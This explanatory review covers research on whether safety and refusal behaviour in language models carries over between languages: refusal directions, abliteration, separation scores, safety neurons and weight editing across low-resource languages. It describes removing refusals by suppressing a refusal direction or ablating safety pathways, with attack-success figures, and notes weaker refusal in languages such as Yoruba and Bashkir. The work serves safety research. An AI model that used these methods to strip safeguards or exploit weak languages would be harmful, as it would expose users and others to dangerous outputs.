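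### Do larger models share concepts between languages?

The neuron-level evidence for transfer comes mainly from one small model and one training method. Larger and newer models share many concepts between languages, but most of the research showing this is about ordinary words and facts, not toxicity.

In 2025, Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness activate whatever the language, and they trigger a concept of largeness that the model expresses in the language of the question. Anthropic also found that larger models share more of this processing between languages.

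*When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses a causal test to study how shared concepts develop during pretraining. The researchers take a model's internal state while it is translating the word for "mill" and insert that state while the model is translating the word for "skirt" into French. If the model then writes the French word for "mill", the inserted state must represent the concept separately from the output language. They repeat the test on versions of the model saved during pretraining.

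Models don't have to be trained mostly on English to develop representations shared across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) studied models trained on different mixes of languages, including one with no English, and found shared representations in the internal layers and language-specific processing in later ones. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) describes neurons involved in refusal that are shared across languages.

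But sharing is far from complete. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identifies many features specific to a single language, mostly in the middle and late layers. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found almost no sharing between English and Mandarin in GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English text, but more in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. Sharing therefore depends on a model's training data. A language with very little pretraining text may use few shared concepts, which would leave few for English DPO to change.

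The most relevant recent evidence on toxicity comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team studied Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into a few active features, often easier to interpret than neurons. For each of 13 languages, they looked for features active more often on 2,000 toxic texts than on 2,000 clean ones.

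Some of the same features appeared in several languages, especially in the middle layers and among European languages. The overlap was somewhat greater in the larger model. Features found using only English text identified toxic text well in several European languages, including Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic.

This supports the idea that newer models partly share their representation of toxicity between languages. But the study tests only whether the features can detect toxic text, and doesn't examine whether they cause the model to write it or how DPO changes them. The poor result in Amharic suggests that English detoxification might work badly in that language, but neither multilingual DPO study covered it.

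## Why does refusal carry over to some languages and not others?

Refusal seems to carry over when a harmful request produces much the same signal inside the model as it does in English. In many smaller languages, the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal, even where researchers can still detect it. In a few, such as Bashkir, it hardly resembles the English signal. Nearly all of this evidence comes from finished chat models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it bears only indirectly on English-only training.

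### What is a refusal direction?

Abliteration works by deleting a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal states on harmful and harmless requests:

r = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

Researchers take both averages at the same layer and the same point near the end of the prompt. Differences in topic and wording mostly cancel out, leaving what the harmful requests have in common.

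Suppose the state had only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The difference between these averages gives the direction (4, 0), so only the first number affects a request's score. That score is how far the request's state extends along the direction, so (4.5, 9) scores 4.5 and (1.5, 0) scores 1.5.

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that, in English, suppressing this direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it could make them refuse harmless ones.

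The name "refusal direction" is slightly misleading, because the calculation compares harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with answered ones. In English the two comparisons are nearly the same, since a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests. In a language where the model answers harmful requests, the calculated direction may represent harmfulness but not refusal, and some papers call it a "harmfulness direction".

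### Many languages share the direction

The main evidence that languages share a refusal direction comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages and used them to calculate refusal directions in several chat models. Suppressing the English direction made every model answer far more harmful requests in every language where it had been safe. Suppressing directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and models then answered around 90% or more of harmful requests.

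The directions were also roughly parallel across languages. If English-only training strengthens refusal along such a direction, it should also strengthen refusal in other languages without any training examples in them.

But the same models were much less safe in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation, meaning that harmful and harmless requests have more similar internal states outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which for each request is

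(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is its average distance from requests of its own kind and b its average distance from the other kind. A request at distances 6 and 8 scores 0.25. An average near 1 means two distinct groups, and one near 0 means heavy overlap. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered, followed by the silhouette score.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
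|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9%, 0.50 | 9.6%, 0.39 | 0.4%, 0.31 |
| German | 3.5%, 0.22 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 1.4%, 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0%, 0.24 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 4.5%, 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9%, 0.23 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 3.1%, 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%, 0.32 | 74.0%, 0.29 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

English has the best separation in all three models, as the explanation predicts, but Yoruba doesn't fit the explanation. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba requests are better separated than German ones, yet Llama answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Poor separation therefore can't be the whole reason for the failure in Yoruba.

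The silhouette score measures how far apart the harmful and harmless requests are, but not where either group lies. Harmful Yoruba requests could be clearly different from harmless ones and still fall short of whatever level triggers a refusal.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request because its internal state doesn't mark the request as harmful, or because it does but this doesn't lead to a refusal. The output looks the same in both cases.

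*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tried to distinguish these in 23 languages with the same three models. The team calculated one direction from pooled data in ten high-resource languages, then scored requests in the other languages along it. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in the six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The scores still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In most languages, including some where the model rarely refused, a random harmful request had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one.

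Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

Suppose, for example, that a model refuses any request that scores above 6, and that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Chance that a harmful request outscores a harmless one |
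|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 3 | 98% | 2% | more than 99% |
| Another language | 5 | 1 | 25% | less than 0.1% | 97% |

The second language has an excellent harm signal by the last measure, but the model refuses only a quarter of harmful requests in that language. A threshold of 3 for that language would raise the refusal rate to 91%, but the model would also refuse 9% of harmless requests.

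To test a correction of this kind, the team trained a small classifier on the models' internal states, mostly with data from high-resource languages, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, they added the shared direction to the model's state; otherwise, they removed it. Across the three models and six languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

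The averages hide very different problems:

| Model and language | Harmful refused, before → after | Harmless refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Swahili | 86.2% → 96.7% | 1.0% → 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Yoruba | 66.6% → 90.4% | 30.4% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Sinhala | 40.9% → 64.2% | 4.8% → 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Yoruba | 43.5% → 87.2% | 39.8% → 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Amharic | 4.4% → 32.2% | 5.4% → 10.4% |

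Before the correction, Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba almost equally often, so its refusals had little to do with harm. In Amharic it hardly refused anything, and it still answered most harmful requests after the correction.

The remaining failures also differed by model. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had labelled correctly but the model answered even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two types.

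The paper's title overstates the case a little. Finding a harm signal with a classifier doesn't show that the model uses it, and a signal that shrinks in Amharic is arguably a weaker representation of harm. The distinction between a weak signal and a missing one is still useful in practice, because a new threshold can compensate only for a weak one.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also supports the two-step picture. It examined a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word fragment. In the middle layers, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages were nearly parallel (cosine similarity 0.90). But the change that accompanied a refusal was largest in later layers and almost at right angles to the harm direction. Such a model could detect harm in all these languages and still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

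For the least-resourced languages, the harm signal itself may weaken. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) detected harm reliably from internal states for languages such as Turkish and Hindi, but its accuracy for Yoruba and Zulu approached chance in the late layers. The 23-language results for Yoruba were better, but they came from earlier layers, so the signal may exist midway through the model and then weaken.

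### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language that Wang and colleagues tested. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Ivanova calculated a direction from each language and suppressed it while the model answered requests in all four. Simply counting the harmful answers afterwards would be misleading, because in Tajik the rate could hardly rise further. She therefore calculated

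(harmful rate after − harmful rate before) / (1 − harmful rate before)

which is the share of the model's original refusals that disappeared. A negative figure means that the model refused more than before.

| Direction taken from | Refusals lost in English | In Belarusian | In Bashkir | In Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | more than 99% | more than 99% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
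| Bashkir | 1% | 25% | −130% | −91% |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

The English direction worked everywhere, and the Belarusian one worked well except in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction did little in English and was counterproductive in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusal in any language. That is too strong for the Tajik direction, which removed nearly two thirds of refusals in Belarusian.

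The model refused only 8% to 12% of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in those languages may contain little information about refusal. The poor results for the two languages as sources therefore don't prove that the model handles refusal separately in them. The few refusals it did produce depended heavily on the English direction, but because there were so few, the figures in the last two columns are less certain than the others.

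Adding the English direction supports the same conclusion. It cut harmful answers from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in all three languages if the signal is strong enough. Ivanova doesn't report how this affected responses to harmless requests, and the model may have refused many of those too.

Geometric similarity between directions predicted these effects poorly. At the layer used for English, only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions were nearly at right angles to it. Yet the Tajik direction had a large effect in Belarusian, and the Belarusian direction had much less effect in Bashkir than the English one did. The Bashkir direction was more similar to the English one in later layers, and the Tajik direction was more similar to it in earlier layers, so comparing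 directions at a single layer can miss similarities at others.

Separation, measured by silhouette score, matched safety better here than in the earlier study. The scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. Some of the drop could come from translation, since the requests were machine-translated. Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

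### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its researchers calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests separately in each language, then measured how much of the English difference it reproduced:

retained signal = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The retained signal equals the cosine similarity of the two directions multiplied by their relative length. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine was 0.46 and the Swahili difference was 59% as long as the English one, so Swahili retained 27% of the signal. The table gives the retained signal for literal translations at layer 16.

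| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

The results barely changed when the requests were replaced with versions that native speakers had rewritten to suit local culture. In Llama, for example, the retained signal for Swahili was 27.7% with these versions. The weak connection to English therefore seems to come mainly from the language and not from unfamiliar cultural references.

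This doesn't necessarily contradict the 23-language study, which found a usable harm signal in Amharic and Swahili. The gap between harmful and harmless requests along a direction can be much smaller than in English and still separate them, provided that scores within each group vary even less. The 23-language study also chose the best layer for each model and pooled ten languages, while this one compared each language with English at a single layer, and the two studies used requests from different datasets.

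The researchers describe their evidence as correlational. They didn't change the models' internal states to test whether a stronger link to English would produce refusals. They also warn that the models split Amharic text into many tiny fragments, which could distort the measurements for reasons unrelated to safety.

Their check on behaviour is hard to interpret. On average, the models gave standard refusal phrases a combined probability of about 1%, which the paper treats as a failure to refuse in over 98.8% of cases. But a model can refuse in other words, and Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili requests in the 23-language study, although those requests were different. The probability was also highest in Hausa (3.6%), despite its having one of the weakest links to English, and was only 0.2% in Swahili.

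Native speakers who read the outputs found both kinds of failure. Mistral answered one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, which suggests that it understood the request. Some Twi outputs from AfriqueQwen, a fourth model, copied the prompt or drifted into Bible verses, which are problems that no refusal signal can fix.

### Strengthening the shared pathways

If languages share part of the machinery for refusal, training that part should help all of them. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in three chat models. They identified neurons that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then looked for links between neurons in neighbouring layers, counting two neurons as linked if they tended to be active together or if changing one altered the other. They call a set of these links a safety pathway.

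Some of the links found in English also appeared in other languages. Replacing the activity of the neurons in these shared links with its average on harmless requests raised attack success across languages other than English from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The same change to an equal number of random links had almost no effect, so the shared neurons matter for refusal.

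The team then fine-tuned the models on refusals, updating only the weights tied to the English pathway, less than 1% of the total. The training data included English and translations into other languages. On AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 3.8% to 0.2% in Gemma 2 9B and from 24.4% to 1.0% in Llama. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. XSTest is an English test, and the team doesn't report translating it, so over-refusal in languages such as Bengali is unclear.

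A version trained on English alone gives a more direct test of transfer. The averages below include English.

| Model and test | Before | English only | English and other languages | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 15.2% | 5.9% | 1.8% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 22.8% | 23.4% | 8.3% | −4% |

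(The paper prints Qwen's two starting rates the other way round. That looks like a mistake, because elsewhere it gives Qwen a higher rate on MultiJail than on AdvBench-x. If the printed order is right, English-only training made Qwen considerably worse on MultiJail.)

On MultiJail, English-only training achieved most of the possible improvement in Gemma but none in Qwen. Sharing a pathway with English evidently does not guarantee transfer. As with RefusEU, some of the multilingual set's advantage may come from having more examples.

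Miao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why transfer can fail. When a small training step on English data changes the weights, the loss in another language changes by roughly

−η (g_English · g_other)

where η is the step size and each g lists how the loss in that language responds to each weight. With two weights, let g_English be (2, 0) and η be 0.01. A language with g = (1, 3) gets a loss reduction of 0.02, half the English one. A language with g = (0, 3) gets nothing, because English training never changes the weight it depends on.

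Instead of measuring these quantities directly, the team compared how each shared neuron responded to harm in English and in the other languages. The responses were similar in every language they tested, and generally more similar in languages with more pretraining text.

In another test, Gemma's training data left out one language at a time (Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali). Average attack success in the omitted languages still fell from 3.7% to 0.7% on AdvBench-x and from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. This is good evidence of transfer to unseen languages, though the training data still covered several others.

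### Editing the weights directly

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (February 2026) reports that amplifying a set of English "safety neurons" reduced harmful answers in several languages, but by very different amounts. Languages with little text online shared fewer of these neurons with English.

They then calculated a change to the weights, ΔW, that would make harmful requests in other languages activate the safety neurons as English ones do. The calculation minimises

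‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The X variables hold the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests, and D is the gap between the current activity of the safety neurons and the English target. The first term closes that gap, the second limits side effects on harmless requests, and the third keeps the change small. γ and λ set the balance between the three terms.

The number of unsafe answers from Llama 3.2 1B, out of 313 in each language, fell from 31 to 4 in Vietnamese, from 104 to 38 in Indonesian and from 149 to 81 in Japanese. It fell by a much smaller percentage in Bengali, from 179 to 144, and rose slightly in Hebrew, from 109 to 115. The Hebrew number also rose in the 3B version, but in Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 48 to 24.

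The researchers used machine-translated harmful and harmless requests in all eight test languages, so these results are not evidence for English-only transfer. They call the evaluation "zero-shot" because the test requests were new, although the languages were not. They also didn't measure over-refusal. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge mostly stayed close to their starting values, but a model can keep those scores and still refuse too many harmless requests.

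### Which explanation is right?

The most hopeful reading of the shared-direction results is that poor recognition of harm is the main obstacle. If so, English-only training should be enough once a model has learned a language well. Models would become safer in the languages where refusal now fails as developers train them on more ordinary text in those languages, without new safety examples.

If the harmfulness signal is present but too weak in some language, even a model fluent in that language could keep answering harmful requests in it, because English examples teach the model a refusal threshold that fits only English scores. Stronger English training might make the model refuse more requests in every language, but it could also increase over-refusal. A few dozen examples in each language might work better.

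The 70B model trained by Krasnodębska and colleagues could be an example of this, since it still answered about a fifth of harmful Slovenian requests after English-only training. Nobody has published harm scores for that model, so it could also be poor at recognizing that the requests are harmful.

The African-language study suggests a more lasting failure, in which harmful requests in some languages barely trigger the mechanism that produces refusals in English. If so, more English examples would change little. Adding the English refusal direction can make models refuse in Bashkir, Tajik and Amharic, which counts against the most extreme version of this view. But it doesn't show that the models would ever produce enough of that signal themselves.

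A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could make two copies of a raw pretrained model that handles Bashkir badly, and further pretrain one on ordinary Bashkir text with no safety content. They would then give both copies the same English-only refusal training, measure the harm scores and refusals for harmful and harmless Bashkir requests, and try correcting the threshold with a few Bashkir examples.

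| Main obstacle | Effect of more ordinary Bashkir text | Effect of a corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the harm | Harm scores separate better and refusals rise | Little improvement |
| The harm signal is too weak | Refusals rise only if the scores also rise | Large improvement, even without the extra text |
| Bashkir barely uses the English mechanism | Fluency improves but refusals stay rare | Little improvement |

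The answer could easily differ between models, as the remaining failures in Gemma and Qwen did, so the experiment would need more than one model family. It should also include a third copy with Bashkir refusals in its training data, to show how safe the model could become in Bashkir.
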